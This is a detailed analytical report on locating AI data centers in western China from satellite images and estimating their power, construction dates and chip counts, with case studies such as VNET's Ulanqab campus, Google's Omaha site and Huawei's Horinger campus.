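Software that could find data centers in satellite images by itself would remove the need for a lead. The best open evidence that this might work is still Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier, the basis for Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of 10 MW. The four sites it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. The site planned at Shuanghe would probably fall in that range.

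False alarms are also a problem. If a region has 20,000 large roofs and five data centers, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce about 200 false alarms. An analyst would need a sharp image of each one, and buying these images at 30-centimeter resolution could cost more than monitoring several known campuses for a year. A classifier trained mostly on American sites might also do worse in China, where open-air substations are less common.

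In 2026, FAS described automated detection as still "primarily conceptual" because it needs a large set of training images and data centers resemble other industrial buildings. That seems a little too pessimistic given Clymer's result, but it is a fair description of searching a whole province. Commercial tools concentrate on the easier task of monitoring known sites. Vantor (2026) advertises object detection that tracks construction, including whether work has stalled and whether major equipment has arrived. For now, automation is probably most useful for flagging new clearings in a few chosen parks for a person to check.

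### How complete the search is

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its tracker covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI infers the world's total capacity from chip sales. Coverage has grown quickly from the 15% that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported for November 2025.

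The global figure is a poor guide to coverage of China. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, although it accepts smaller ones outside the United States, and it had only a handful of Chinese entries in the autumn. Chinese owners also hold only about 5.5% of the AI chips in the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use (1.12 million of 20.2 million). This share measures the number of chips rather than their computing capacity, and it may miss smuggled chips. Still, it suggests that a tracker could omit every site in China and cover more than 90% of the world's AI chips.

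Epoch AI also acknowledges that its search may miss many sites below 100 MW and that these could add up to a significant amount of computing. The tracker's focus on very large sites may understate the importance of small ones in China, because local governments and carriers there have spread their projects over many cities.

The Madison County case doesn't resolve FAS's doubts about finding sites from images alone, because Epoch AI already knew the county and the company. A search that relies on such leads will miss sites that have none. Gui'an's filings include coordinates and building lists, but Epoch AI warns that permit publication varies widely between local governments. A region that publishes more than another will therefore appear to have more data centers, even if both are building at the same rate.

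An analyst who finds nothing should record which parks the search covered, the dates and resolution of the images, and the smallest site that would have been visible. Others can then check a specific finding, such as "no new clearing above five hectares in this park between March and September." Concluding that Qinghai has no AI data centers would require a far more thorough search than anyone has published.

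## Estimating power from cooling plant and substations

A data hall's cooling plant must remove the heat its servers produce, so a hall with 100 MW of IT power needs somewhat more than 100 MW of cooling. An analyst who can count the outdoor cooling units can therefore estimate the hall's IT power.

AI servers make the link between cooling and power especially close. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers. Blowing air through the room can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. A water-cooled chiller then moves the heat to a second water loop, which runs through a cooling tower. An air-cooled chiller needs no tower because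 it blows outside air over its own coils.

### The two formulas

Epoch AI converts a count of cooling units into power in two steps:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat that doesn't come from servers, such as losses in power supplies and lighting. As a rule of thumb, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* attributes 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't reach the servers to cooling, 15 to 30% to electrical losses, and 5 to 20% to lighting and other uses. At a peak PUE of 1.4, these three uses together equal 40% of IT power. If everything except cooling makes up 20 to 40% of that, it adds heat equal to 8 to 16% of IT power, so an overhead of about 1.1 is reasonable.

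Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value. In China, 1.4 seems the safer default for a telecom carrier's data hall, while 1.2 may suit Alibaba or Tencent. For the same IT power, using 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the estimate of total facility power by about 17%.

### What one unit can remove

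The capacity of a single cooling unit is the hardest number to get, because no image shows it. Epoch AI predicts it from the unit's floor space and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products.

The heat an air-cooled chiller removes depends on how much air passes over its coils. Manufacturers use fans of broadly similar size, so the number of fans is a fair guide to capacity. A cooling tower's capacity depends on its airflow and on the volume of porous material the water trickles through, both of which grow with the tower's footprint. Fan diameter matters because airflow rises with the area the blades sweep, so at the same air speed a fan twice as wide moves four times as much air.

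*Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, by Barth, Menberg and colleagues, publishes formulas that give 53.3 kilowatts per fan, based on 527 air-cooled models, and 130.5 kilowatts per square meter of footprint, based on 634 cooling towers with fans on top.

In tests on real equipment, the fan formula overestimated the total capacity of 36 air-cooled chillers on a German research campus by 7.7%, and its estimates for chillers above 400 kilowatts were all within 25%. The tower formula overestimated the total capacity of 596 towers in Manhattan by 23%, with an average error of 48%, and its estimates were generally too high for the largest towers. Estimates from chiller fan counts therefore deserve more trust than estimates from tower footprints. Both formulas may be less accurate for Chinese sites, since the data came mostly from American, European and Japanese manufacturers.

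### From fans to megawatts

Suppose a satellite image at 30-centimeter resolution shows 60 air-cooled chillers beside a telecom carrier's data hall in Ningxia. Each chiller has 24 fans, the same number Epoch AI counted on the units at OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas.

1. One chiller removes 24 × 53.3 kilowatts, or about 1.28 MW.
2. Sixty chillers remove about 77 MW.
3. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives 70 MW of IT power.
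4. Multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 98 MW of total facility power.

Epoch AI believes that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Applying that margin here gives a range of 50 to 98 MW of IT power, with roughly a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. A counting mistake would add further error. If a blurry image led the analyst to count 20 fans per chiller instead of 24, the central estimate would drop to 58 MW.

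Counting more chillers doesn't narrow the range much, because sixty identical chillers all share the same error. Barth and colleagues found an uncertainty of 51% for a typical Manhattan building but only 4 to 5% for a whole district, because the errors of many different machines partly cancel. A total for a province with many different designs could likewise be proportionally more accurate than the figure for any one hall, if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly.

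### Google's Omaha site

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity of two sites and describes its estimates for both as near-perfect. At one of them, Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI describes a building with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and its model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. A state permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals about 212 MW at the standard conversion of three gallons per minute for each 4.396 kilowatts.

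The match is less simple than it appears in the caption. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from the state's environment department, assigns that flow to 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, or sections, so the flow works out to 7.6 MW per cell and 106 MW per building.

The model's 210.5 MW most likely also covers both buildings, although the caption attaches it to a picture of one. The tower formula from Barth and colleagues supports this. A cell that removed 15 MW would need about 115 square meters, a square nearly 11 meters on each side, which is large for a 5.5-meter fan. A 7.5 MW cell would need only about 58 square meters. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* also lists just 79 MW of IT power per building. If the figure does cover both buildings, the check holds, but the Omaha benchmark should be about 105 MW of cooling per building. If the caption is right, the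 model overestimated that building's cooling by a factor of two.

The Omaha figures also show that an overhead of 1.1 is too low for some sites, since 105 MW of cooling divided by 79 MW of IT power is 1.33. Part of the difference is heat from the chiller's compressor, which the cooling tower also has to remove. The conversion from water flow allows 25% for this heat. Spare capacity could also account for some of the difference.

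Epoch AI has also compared its model with less direct evidence, such as estimates of IT power based on the number of chips, and the model's output was between 77% and 118% of the reference value. That is encouraging, but Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Based on product specifications, estimates could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large, at least when it has identified the equipment correctly.

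Combining several kinds of evidence helps to estimate power. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power for one building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

### The mistake at Fairwater

Epoch AI made its worst published error at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, where it mistook large fans for cooling towers. The model returned 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water.

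Epoch AI's mistake is easy to understand, because from above, the fans at Fairwater would look much like those at Omaha. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, cool the water at Fairwater. Scaling up Omaha's 7.6 MW per cell by fan area gives about 9.3 MW per fan, or 1.6 GW for all 172, which is close to Epoch AI's result.

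Treating the fans as dry equipment gives a very different estimate. If a chiller fan one meter across removes 53.3 kW, a 6.1-meter fan, which sweeps 37 times the area, should remove about 2 MW, and all 172 fans about 340 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the first building, based on company disclosures, filings and other evidence but not on the cooling model.

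SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), a post by a company that sells data center monitoring, lists only 114 MW for the first facility, less than Epoch AI's figure. Scaling up from small fans is too crude to show which figure is right, but it fits Epoch AI's better, because at 114 MW each of those enormous fans would remove less than 0.7 MW of heat.

The same mistake is a risk in western China, where scarce water gives operators a reason to choose dry cooling. A fan array that is very large for the building beside it suggests dry cooling, since dry equipment needs more fans to remove the same heat. White vapor above the fans on a cold day suggests evaporative cooling. An environmental filing that lists water consumption is better evidence than either. If the cooling type remains uncertain, the analyst should publish estimates for both types, even if they differ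 by a factor of four.

### Substations as a second estimate

Analysts can also estimate power from a substation. Its transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close to megawatts for a data center. The sum of their ratings is an upper limit on the power the grid can deliver through them. This limit applies to total facility power, so the analyst has to divide it by peak PUE to get the limit on IT power.

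The best-documented example is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, marked two substations on a Google Earth image, an existing 8 MW one to the northeast and a future 150 MW one to the northwest. A third later appeared to the southeast. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW because it was roughly the same size as the northwestern one.

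The utility's own figures support the inference. In May 2025 it said that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and that another substation was under construction to supply 150 MW more. The total of 300 MW is far more precise than the 200 to 500 MW estimated from the cooling plant. But this was hardly a blind test, because the image that FAS used to compare the substations dates from October 2025, five months after the utility announced the additional 150 MW.

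The comparison also worked because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation next door. Without such a reference, a substation's size is weak evidence of its capacity. An existing substation's capacity can also change. DatacenterDynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee* reported a plan to raise the old supply from 8 MW to 50 MW, and an upgrade like that might be hard to see in an image. Colossus also had 12 gas turbines on site in October 2025, and the substation total wouldn't include their output.

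Backup generators provide another check. The draft permit for Omaha lists 41 large diesel engines for the first building. Based on their fuel use, the engines could supply roughly 118 MW, assuming they turn about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Epoch AI's figure of 79 MW for IT power implies about 95 MW for the whole facility, so the engines could power the entire building with some capacity to spare. Not every operator buys that much backup, and Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have less.

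### Chinese voltages and transformers

The voltage of the incoming line gives an analyst a first, rough range for the site's power. A single 110-kilovolt (kV) circuit typically carries around 100 MW, and a 220 kV circuit can carry several hundred. Higher-voltage lines generally have taller towers with wider arms, and an analyst can sometimes measure these dimensions from the towers' shadows. Tenders and environmental filings usually state the voltage.

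Inner Mongolia's western grid, Guizhou and Xinjiang mostly supply very large customers at 110 or 220 kV. Qinghai and part of Ningxia use 330 kV where other provinces use 220 kV. The table lists common transformer ratings at each level. The last column assumes two equal transformers, either of which can carry the whole load if the other fails.

| Supply voltage | Common rating per transformer | Secure supply from a pair |
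|---|---|---|
| 35 kV | 10–31.5 MVA | 10–30 MW |
| 110 kV | 40–63 MVA | 40–60 MW |
| 220 kV | 120–240 MVA | 115–230 MW |
| 330 kV | 240–360 MVA | 230–340 MW |

Customers can order transformers in other sizes. The first three at Huawei Cloud's AZ3 site in Gui'an average 100 MVA each, at 220 kV. Together they could deliver about 285 MW, or 190 MW if Huawei keeps enough capacity in reserve to cover the loss of one. Dividing these figures by a peak PUE of between 1.2 and 1.4 gives an IT power of 136 to 238 MW. That range is almost as wide as the one from a fan count, even though the filing gives the exact transformer capacity.

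AZ3's power would be much harder to estimate without the filing, because its transformers are indoors and an analyst can't count them. Building size is a poor substitute, since some indoor substations use gas-insulated switchgear, which fits high-voltage equipment into much less space than an open yard needs. Two buildings of the same size could therefore have very different capacities. For an enclosed substation with no paperwork, the voltage of the incoming line may be the best evidence available, and it supports little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

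Shared substations are the other common problem. A large public substation in an industrial park may supply a dozen factories as well as a data center, so its capacity is only an upper limit for any one customer. According to MLGW, there is a very large utility substation just west of xAI's second Memphis site, on Tulane Road. An analyst who attributed all of that substation's capacity to xAI could badly overestimate the site's power. Even a substation inside a data center's fence may serve several halls. Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) describes a new 225 kV substation near Paris that supports two data center buildings.

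Small sites may have no substation of their own. A project of 5 or 6 MW, like the one planned at Shuanghe, could draw power from a public substation through a few buried 10 kV cables.

A substation can be finished long before the building it serves starts operating. At Fairwater, the substation for the second building was complete in September 2025, when the building was only a foundation. Epoch AI doesn't expect that building to operate before February 2027. A finished substation's capacity may therefore include power for years of planned expansion.

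### Installed capacity and actual load

Both methods estimate how much power a site could use. On an ordinary day it will probably use less, and sometimes far less.

In an Inner Mongolian winter, a cooling plant sized for summer can remove the same heat with many of its fans switched off, so stationary fans in a January image are poor evidence of idle servers. Cold weather also reduces the site's total draw. In the Ningxia example, 28 MW of the 98 MW goes to everything except servers, and by the SemiAnalysis rule of thumb, cooling takes 17 to 22 MW of that. With the compressors off, the site might draw about 80 MW while the servers run at the same load as in July.

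Climate can also distort the estimate of capacity. A dry cooler removes heat in proportion to the temperature gap between the water and the air. If the water arrives at 45°C, the gap is 15 degrees in a design for 30°C summers but only 5 in a design for 40°C summers, so the same fans can remove up to three times as much heat in the cooler place. (The effect is much smaller for chillers, which use compressors to widen the gap.) A formula based on hotter conditions would therefore underestimate the capacity of a site in a cool part of Qinghai. Altitude has the opposite effect. At 2,200 meters, roughly the height of Xining, the air is about a fifth thinner than at sea level, so each fan moves less air by weight and removes less heat. An analyst who doesn't know the design conditions should widen the range rather than try to correct for both.

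Barth and colleagues note that many data centers install one more chiller than they need, and that images can't distinguish backup units from active ones. One spare in a group of 21 has little effect on the estimate, but if every group of six includes a spare, a sixth of the visible capacity is in reserve. Checking which fans are turning may not help, because an operator can run all the units slowly instead of leaving one idle.

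The largest gap between installed cooling and actual power use often comes from halls that are only partly full. An operator may install all the cooling at once and add servers over months or years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows for this by applying a reported rack occupancy of about 76% to its estimate of chips at the campus.

Thermal images can sometimes reveal a partial load. SynMax flew a thermal drone over Fairwater on August 20, 2026, two months after Microsoft announced that the first facility was fully operational. Some sections of the cooling array were distinctly warm and others were close to air temperature, which SynMax interprets as a partial or rising load. That is plausible, but an array with plenty of spare capacity might look similar on a mild day even if every rack were full. The neighboring hall showed no strong thermal signal from above, but it has cooling units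 along its sides, so it was not necessarily idle.

These effects can add up. If one in six chillers at the Ningxia hall is a spare, the 70 MW of IT power falls to 58 MW. If only 76% of the racks are also in use, the servers would draw about 44 MW at full load. An analyst using Epoch AI's model should be careful about deducting for spare chillers, because a model tuned on real sites probably already allows for some. The deduction for unused racks depends on information that images rarely provide.

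## Dating construction and the start of operation

An analyst needs dates as well as megawatts to tell whether a campus added 200 MW in two years or six. Analysts can date outdoor activity well from satellite images, but servers start up indoors, so many published start dates depend on an assumed installation time.

### The order of construction

The Federation of American Scientists lists the construction stages an analyst can expect to see. Builders clear the site and lay out the halls, then pour foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and outer walls, and install the cooling plant and substation. The last stage is commissioning, when engineers test the finished systems.

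Once the roof is on, fit-out begins and satellite images show much less of the progress. For American sites, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI postpones the estimated date until there is evidence of both.

The order of the stages can vary. At a campus in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, the builders installed chillers before any of the roofs were complete, so an analyst who treated cooling units as a sign of a nearly finished building would have dated its completion too early. In 2025, Meta ran AI chips in large tents while the permanent buildings were still going up, so an analyst waiting for a permanent roof would have missed the start of operation. Clearing at that site began on April 27 and the first structures appeared on June 22, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction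 Trends* (2026).

### Date bounds and the Ajman announcement

An event seen in one image but not in the previous one happened between the two dates. If the images are 60 days apart, the midpoint is at most 30 days from the true date. A duration depends on two such estimates, one for the start and one for the end, so its uncertainty can be much larger.

At the Ajman site, for example, the only signs of development on May 3, 2024, were two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. The outline of the site was visible by October 14. The steel frame still looked incomplete on August 22, 2025, and the roof was well advanced by November 13, so the frame was probably finished between those two dates. The time from outline to finished frame was therefore at least 10 months (October 14 to August 22) and at most 18 (May 3 to November 13). Free Sentinel-2 images taken between these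 dates could narrow this range considerably, at least for the outline and the roof.

Gaps between images also matter when an analyst checks a company's claims. The image of unfinished foundations at Ajman was taken 18 days before the developer, Khazna Data Centers, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists considers the claim impossible, but that image alone leaves a little room for doubt. Later images are better evidence. On May 28 and June 10, builders still seemed to be laying pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer, and in August part of the foundation at the eastern end was still exposed. If "steel structures" meant the frame of the whole hall, the announcement was four to seven months early.

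Khazna's schedule became more realistic. In October 2024 the company promised to finish within 15 months, although the Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. By April 2025 it expected to finish an "initial project phase" in December 2026, which fits the images much better. One false claim doesn't discredit everything a company says, but early completion dates deserve particular suspicion. SynMax reports that nearly 600 American projects were once due to start in 2026, and it now expects only about 200 of them to do so.

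### Signs that a hall is running

The most distinctive sign of operation is a colored ghost around a cooling fan. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment as they pass overhead (Keto and Watters, *Velocity Analysis of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images*, 2024). Anything that moves in the meantime appears in a different place in each color. In Keto and Watters's earlier *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2023), boats moving too slowly to form a separate image in each color have a green leading edge and a blue trailing edge.

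*Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (Van Etten, 2024) assumes that one type of satellite records red and blue about 0.56 seconds apart. A large fan turning 100 times a minute would make nearly a full turn in that time. Each color therefore shows the blades at a different angle, and the combined image has colored patches where they don't line up. At 30-centimeter resolution, the 5.5-meter fan of a cooling tower is about 18 pixels across, so the patches can be quite clear. They are probably much harder to see on a one-meter chiller fan, which is about three pixels across.

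A colored ghost shows only that a fan was turning for about a second. Engineers run the fans during testing, before customers move in, and an operator may run the whole cooling plant for a hall that is mostly empty. Color can also come from the image itself. Van Etten mentions rare false "rainbows" and colored fringes around moving clouds. If fixed objects, such as the corners of the roof, have the same fringes, the colors are probably just misaligned. The absence of a ghost is weak evidence too, since the operator may have switched off the fans in cold weather.

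Water vapor above a cooling tower means warm, moist air is coming out. It is easiest to see in winter, when the moisture condenses quickly. On a dry summer afternoon, a tower at full load may produce no visible vapor, and air-cooled chillers produce none at any time of year. At Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI used vapor as evidence that one building was still running in March 2026, nine months after seeing colored ghosts there.

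Snow can also help show which chillers are running. In Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, an image from late December 2025 appears to show snow in the fan openings of some chillers on two buildings. Epoch AI infers that those chillers were off and the others were running, because warm air would have melted the snow. But the servers below an idle chiller may still be running, since the chiller could be a spare or the operator could be cooling the hall with winter air. Wind can also clear snow from a chiller that is off.

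Cars and cranes are weaker evidence. The Federation of American Scientists points out that parked cars show only that staff are probably on site, and before opening the cars may belong to electricians. A crane's removal suggests that the heavy lifting is over, but a crane may also stay to work on the next building or on an unfinished part of one that is already running. xAI's Colossus was already operating when an October 2025 image showed what looked like a storage area for further construction.

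Heat is a more direct sign of servers at work. SatVu's new thermal satellite has photographed at least one data center, in Abilene, Texas, and the reseller UP42 displays the image as a sample on its *SatVu* page. The sample includes no measurement of the site's load, so it doesn't yet test the method. Heat can also mislead during commissioning, when engineers often test the cooling plant with large electric heaters instead of servers. A cooling array that stays warm for several weeks is therefore much more likely to be serving customers than one that is warm in a single image.

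Company statements are also ambiguous. Epoch AI has found that some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when the first group of chips comes online. Comparisons between campuses should use the same milestone where possible.

### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

VNET, a Chinese company, builds data centers and rents space in them to other companies, including large cloud providers. Its campus in Ulanqab is one of the few in western China with a public, dated construction history. The table summarizes the timeline in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which estimates the campus's power based on its cooling equipment.

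| Date | Event | Operating IT power |
|---|---|---|
| March 25, 2024 | Clearing begins for buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| February 5, 2025 | Buildings 1–5 under construction, chillers in place, no finished roof | 0 |
| July 1, 2025 | Building 1 starts operating | 38 MW |
| November 1, 2025 | Buildings 2 and 5 start operating | 171 MW |
| December 1, 2025 | Building 4 starts operating | 221 MW |
| May 6, 2026 | Building 9 has all its chillers but no finished roof | 221 MW |
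| September 1, 2027 | Buildings 1–9 operating (projection) | 700 MW |

The first building took about 15 months from clearing to operation. By December 2025, a little over 20 months after clearing began, the campus had an estimated 221 MW, an average of about 11 MW a month.

The average depends heavily on the period an analyst chooses. From July to December 2025, the campus added 183 MW, or 37 MW a month. It then added nothing for at least eleven months, so the average since clearing fell to about 7 MW a month by the end of October 2026. If the 2027 projection is right, that average will rise to 17 MW a month. Comparisons between campuses should therefore start at clearing and cover a similar number of months, because a campus's average is always highest just after several buildings open together.

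The power estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so the estimate of 11 MW a month has a range of about 8 to 15 MW.

### How much depends on the fit-out

Epoch AI estimated all the 2025 start dates in the table from construction progress, not from seeing the campus in operation. It used images to date the structural completion of each building (April for building 1, August for buildings 2 and 5, and September for building 4) and added three months for fit-out. The next table shows how the results change with other assumptions, counting from the first day of each month as Epoch AI does.

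| Assumed fit-out | Building 1 starts | Months from clearing | All four running | Operating on December 31, 2025 | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | May 2025 | 13 | October 2025 | 221 MW | 12 MW |
| 3 months | July 2025 | 15 | December 2025 | 221 MW | 11 MW |
| 150 days | Late August 2025 | 17 | Late January 2026 | 171 MW | 10 MW |
| 6 months | October 2025 | 18 | March 2026 | 38 MW | 9.5 MW |

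A few extra months of fit-out barely change the monthly average, because the whole period is about 20 months. But they can greatly change the capacity on a particular date. With a six-month fit-out, the campus would have ended 2025 with 38 MW instead of 221 MW. Fit-out time therefore matters more for estimates of China's total AI capacity at the end of a year than for measurements of long-term speed.

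Three months is shorter than the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes for American sites, although the two periods may start at slightly different points, since one runs from structural completion and the other from the finished roof. A short fit-out is plausible for VNET. On an August 2025 call with investors, VNET (2025) said that it uses power and cooling modules built and tested in factories, that its standardized buildings take a third less time to construct, and that customers usually move in quickly after confirming an order. These are the company's own claims, and none of them includes a number of days.

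VNET's accounts are a better check, but they cover only the company as a whole. VNET (2026) reports that its wholesale capacity in service, which it rents out in large blocks, rose by 106 MW in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 183 MW started operating at Ulanqab alone in that quarter. VNET may have counted some of the buildings as in service earlier, when they were structurally complete but had no servers. The figures are more consistent over the whole year, as VNET delivered 404 MW and the Ulanqab estimate for the year would be a little over half of that.

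The figures for actual use are harder to reconcile with full halls. Use across all of VNET's wholesale sites rose by only 41 MW between the end of September and the end of December 2025. If the 183 MW at Ulanqab had been in full use by then, customers elsewhere would have had to stop using about 140 MW, which seems unlikely when VNET's fuller sites were 93% used. According to Pulse 2.0's *VNET*, total use had reached 744 MW by the end of June 2026. That is 162 MW more than in September 2025, still less than the 183 MW at Ulanqab alone.

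The most likely explanation is that the Ulanqab buildings were ready around the end of 2025 but filled up over the following months. Alternatively, Epoch AI may have overestimated their power, or VNET may not include the whole campus in its totals. VNET refers to its campuses by codes such as "N-OR Campus 01", so matching any of them to Ulanqab would be risky without a document linking the two.

Local electricity statistics are another check that doesn't depend on images. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85.2% from a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 MW over 181 days, compared with about 500 MW in the first half of 2025. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, VNET's four buildings would draw 265 to 310 MW at full load, so the increase of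 roughly 420 MW is large enough to include them. But the city had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, and other sites could account for most of the increase. The figure is therefore good evidence that many new servers are running in Ulanqab, but only weak evidence of whose they are.

### Why the western buildings are taking longer

Epoch AI estimates that the eastern buildings (1 to 5) each took roughly a year from land clearing to operation and that the western buildings (6 to 9) are on track to take about two years. Builders cleared the western part of the site in late 2024, and none of its buildings was structurally complete by mid-2026.

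The difference in construction time between the eastern and western buildings is probably smaller than one year against two. By Epoch AI's dates, buildings 1 and 2, both in the eastern group, took 15 and 19 months. Building 3, also in that group, was getting its final roof in August 2025, but Epoch AI still doesn't count it as operating. Building 9, the most advanced in the western group, should start operating by the end of 2026, about two years after site clearing. The projected date for all nine buildings to be operating is September 2027 in the headline figures and "late 2027 or early 2028" in the text, so the slowest western building could take around three years.

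Some of the difference may come from the choice of start date. A builder can clear a large area at once and then construct the buildings in turn, so counting from the clearing makes the later ones look slow. Only buildings 1 to 5 were under construction on February 5, 2025, and all nine had been started by August 1. Counting from the start of each building's own construction, building 9 would take between 17 and 23 months, while building 5 took between 9 and 19. Building 9 is probably slower, but the ranges overlap.

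The western buildings may also have more power capacity. Epoch AI expects the five buildings that aren't yet operating to add 479 MW to the campus. If building 3 is like building 4, at about 50 MW, the four western buildings would average 107 MW each, nearly twice the average of the first four. The western part would then be no slower to build per megawatt than the eastern part, adding roughly 13 MW per month compared with 11. But this comparison relies on a projection, and SynMax's review of 138 American projects found that large sites often went up as fast as small ones.

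Weak demand is another possibility. In June 2025 customers had reserved 55% of the wholesale capacity that VNET had under construction, but by December the share had fallen to 34.5%, which gave the company less reason to hurry. VNET also said in August 2025 that it was watching whether chip supply would slow its customers down. A chip shortage could lead a customer to ask for the building later, though builders could still finish the roof. Both points concern the company as a whole. Demand may also have recovered since then, as Pulse 2.0 reports that a leading cloud provider ordered 345 MW in the second quarter of 2026.

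A general problem at VNET seems less likely. Morningstar's *VNET Group Inc ADR VNET* lists 1,127 MW of wholesale capacity in service at the end of September 2026, 238 MW more than at the start of the year, and another 548 MW under construction. A problem affecting all of Ulanqab doesn't fit well either. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* gives April 2025 as the scheduled start for another large project in the city, and Envision (2026) announced its commissioning 16 months later, though the announcement may cover only a first phase. VNET could still have had trouble with its own grid connection or equipment deliveries.

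The evidence isn't strong enough to choose one explanation. Sentinel-2 images from 2025 could at least show when work on each western building began, which would settle how much of the delay is real. A pause in construction, like the one Epoch AI found at the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in January 2025, should also appear as several months of clear images with no change. Distinguishing a shortage of customers from a shortage of chips would require information from VNET or its tenants.

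## From megawatts to chips: Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's Horinger campus is the best example in western China for following the conversion from power to chips, because Epoch AI published a study of it in November 2026. Epoch AI estimated the campus's capacity at about 81,000 H100e, with a wide margin of error.

### From power to H100-equivalents

When it doesn't know how many chips a site has, Epoch AI estimates the number from IT power:

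- chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. Server overhead accounts for the rest of the server, such as its ordinary processors and memory. IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. Epoch AI calculates server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it replaces both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack.

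Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, imply a chip power of about 900 watts. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 1.57 kilowatts of IT power per chip. At that rate, the 45 MW that Epoch AI estimates for building 4 at Horinger would supply about 28,700 chips.

The second step converts the chips into H100e. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a 910C about 1,500 trillion, so each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e. Building 4 therefore has about 21,800 H100e.

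The factor of 1.74 is a weak point because Huawei's systems differ from Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and the extra networking could raise the power needed per chip. Epoch AI assumes the same chip for VNET's campus in Ulanqab but estimates 123,000 H100e from 221 MW, about 17% more computing per megawatt than at Horinger. At the Ulanqab ratio, Horinger would have about 95,000 H100e.

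### Why the chip type comes from sales records

Different chips can produce the same amount of heat, so analysts can't identify a building's chips from its cooling equipment. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a CoreWeave data center in Norway with 42 MW of IT power and Nvidia B200 chips totaling 51,000 H100e. Building 1 at Horinger also has an estimated 42 MW, but only 19,000 H100e.

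Epoch AI therefore looks at who owns the chips and which models that company was getting shortly before a building opened. It usually assumes that a chip enters service one quarter after its sale. Cottier and Bye (2026) assumed a four-month lag for Horinger in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Building 1 started operating in June 2025, so its chips would date from about February, when the 910C was replacing the older 910B. Cottier and Bye assumed that Building 1 holds a mix of the two, mostly 910Cs, and that the later buildings hold only 910Cs.

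The chips are easier to infer at Horinger than at most Chinese sites. Huawei designs its own AI chips and has little reason to fill its flagship campus with a competitor's. Its documents also describe "hypernode" servers there, which are meant mainly for training and running large AI models. At a campus leased to other companies, knowing the owner doesn't tell an analyst which chips the tenants use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, so an analyst can't assume that a new Chinese data center holds Chinese chips.

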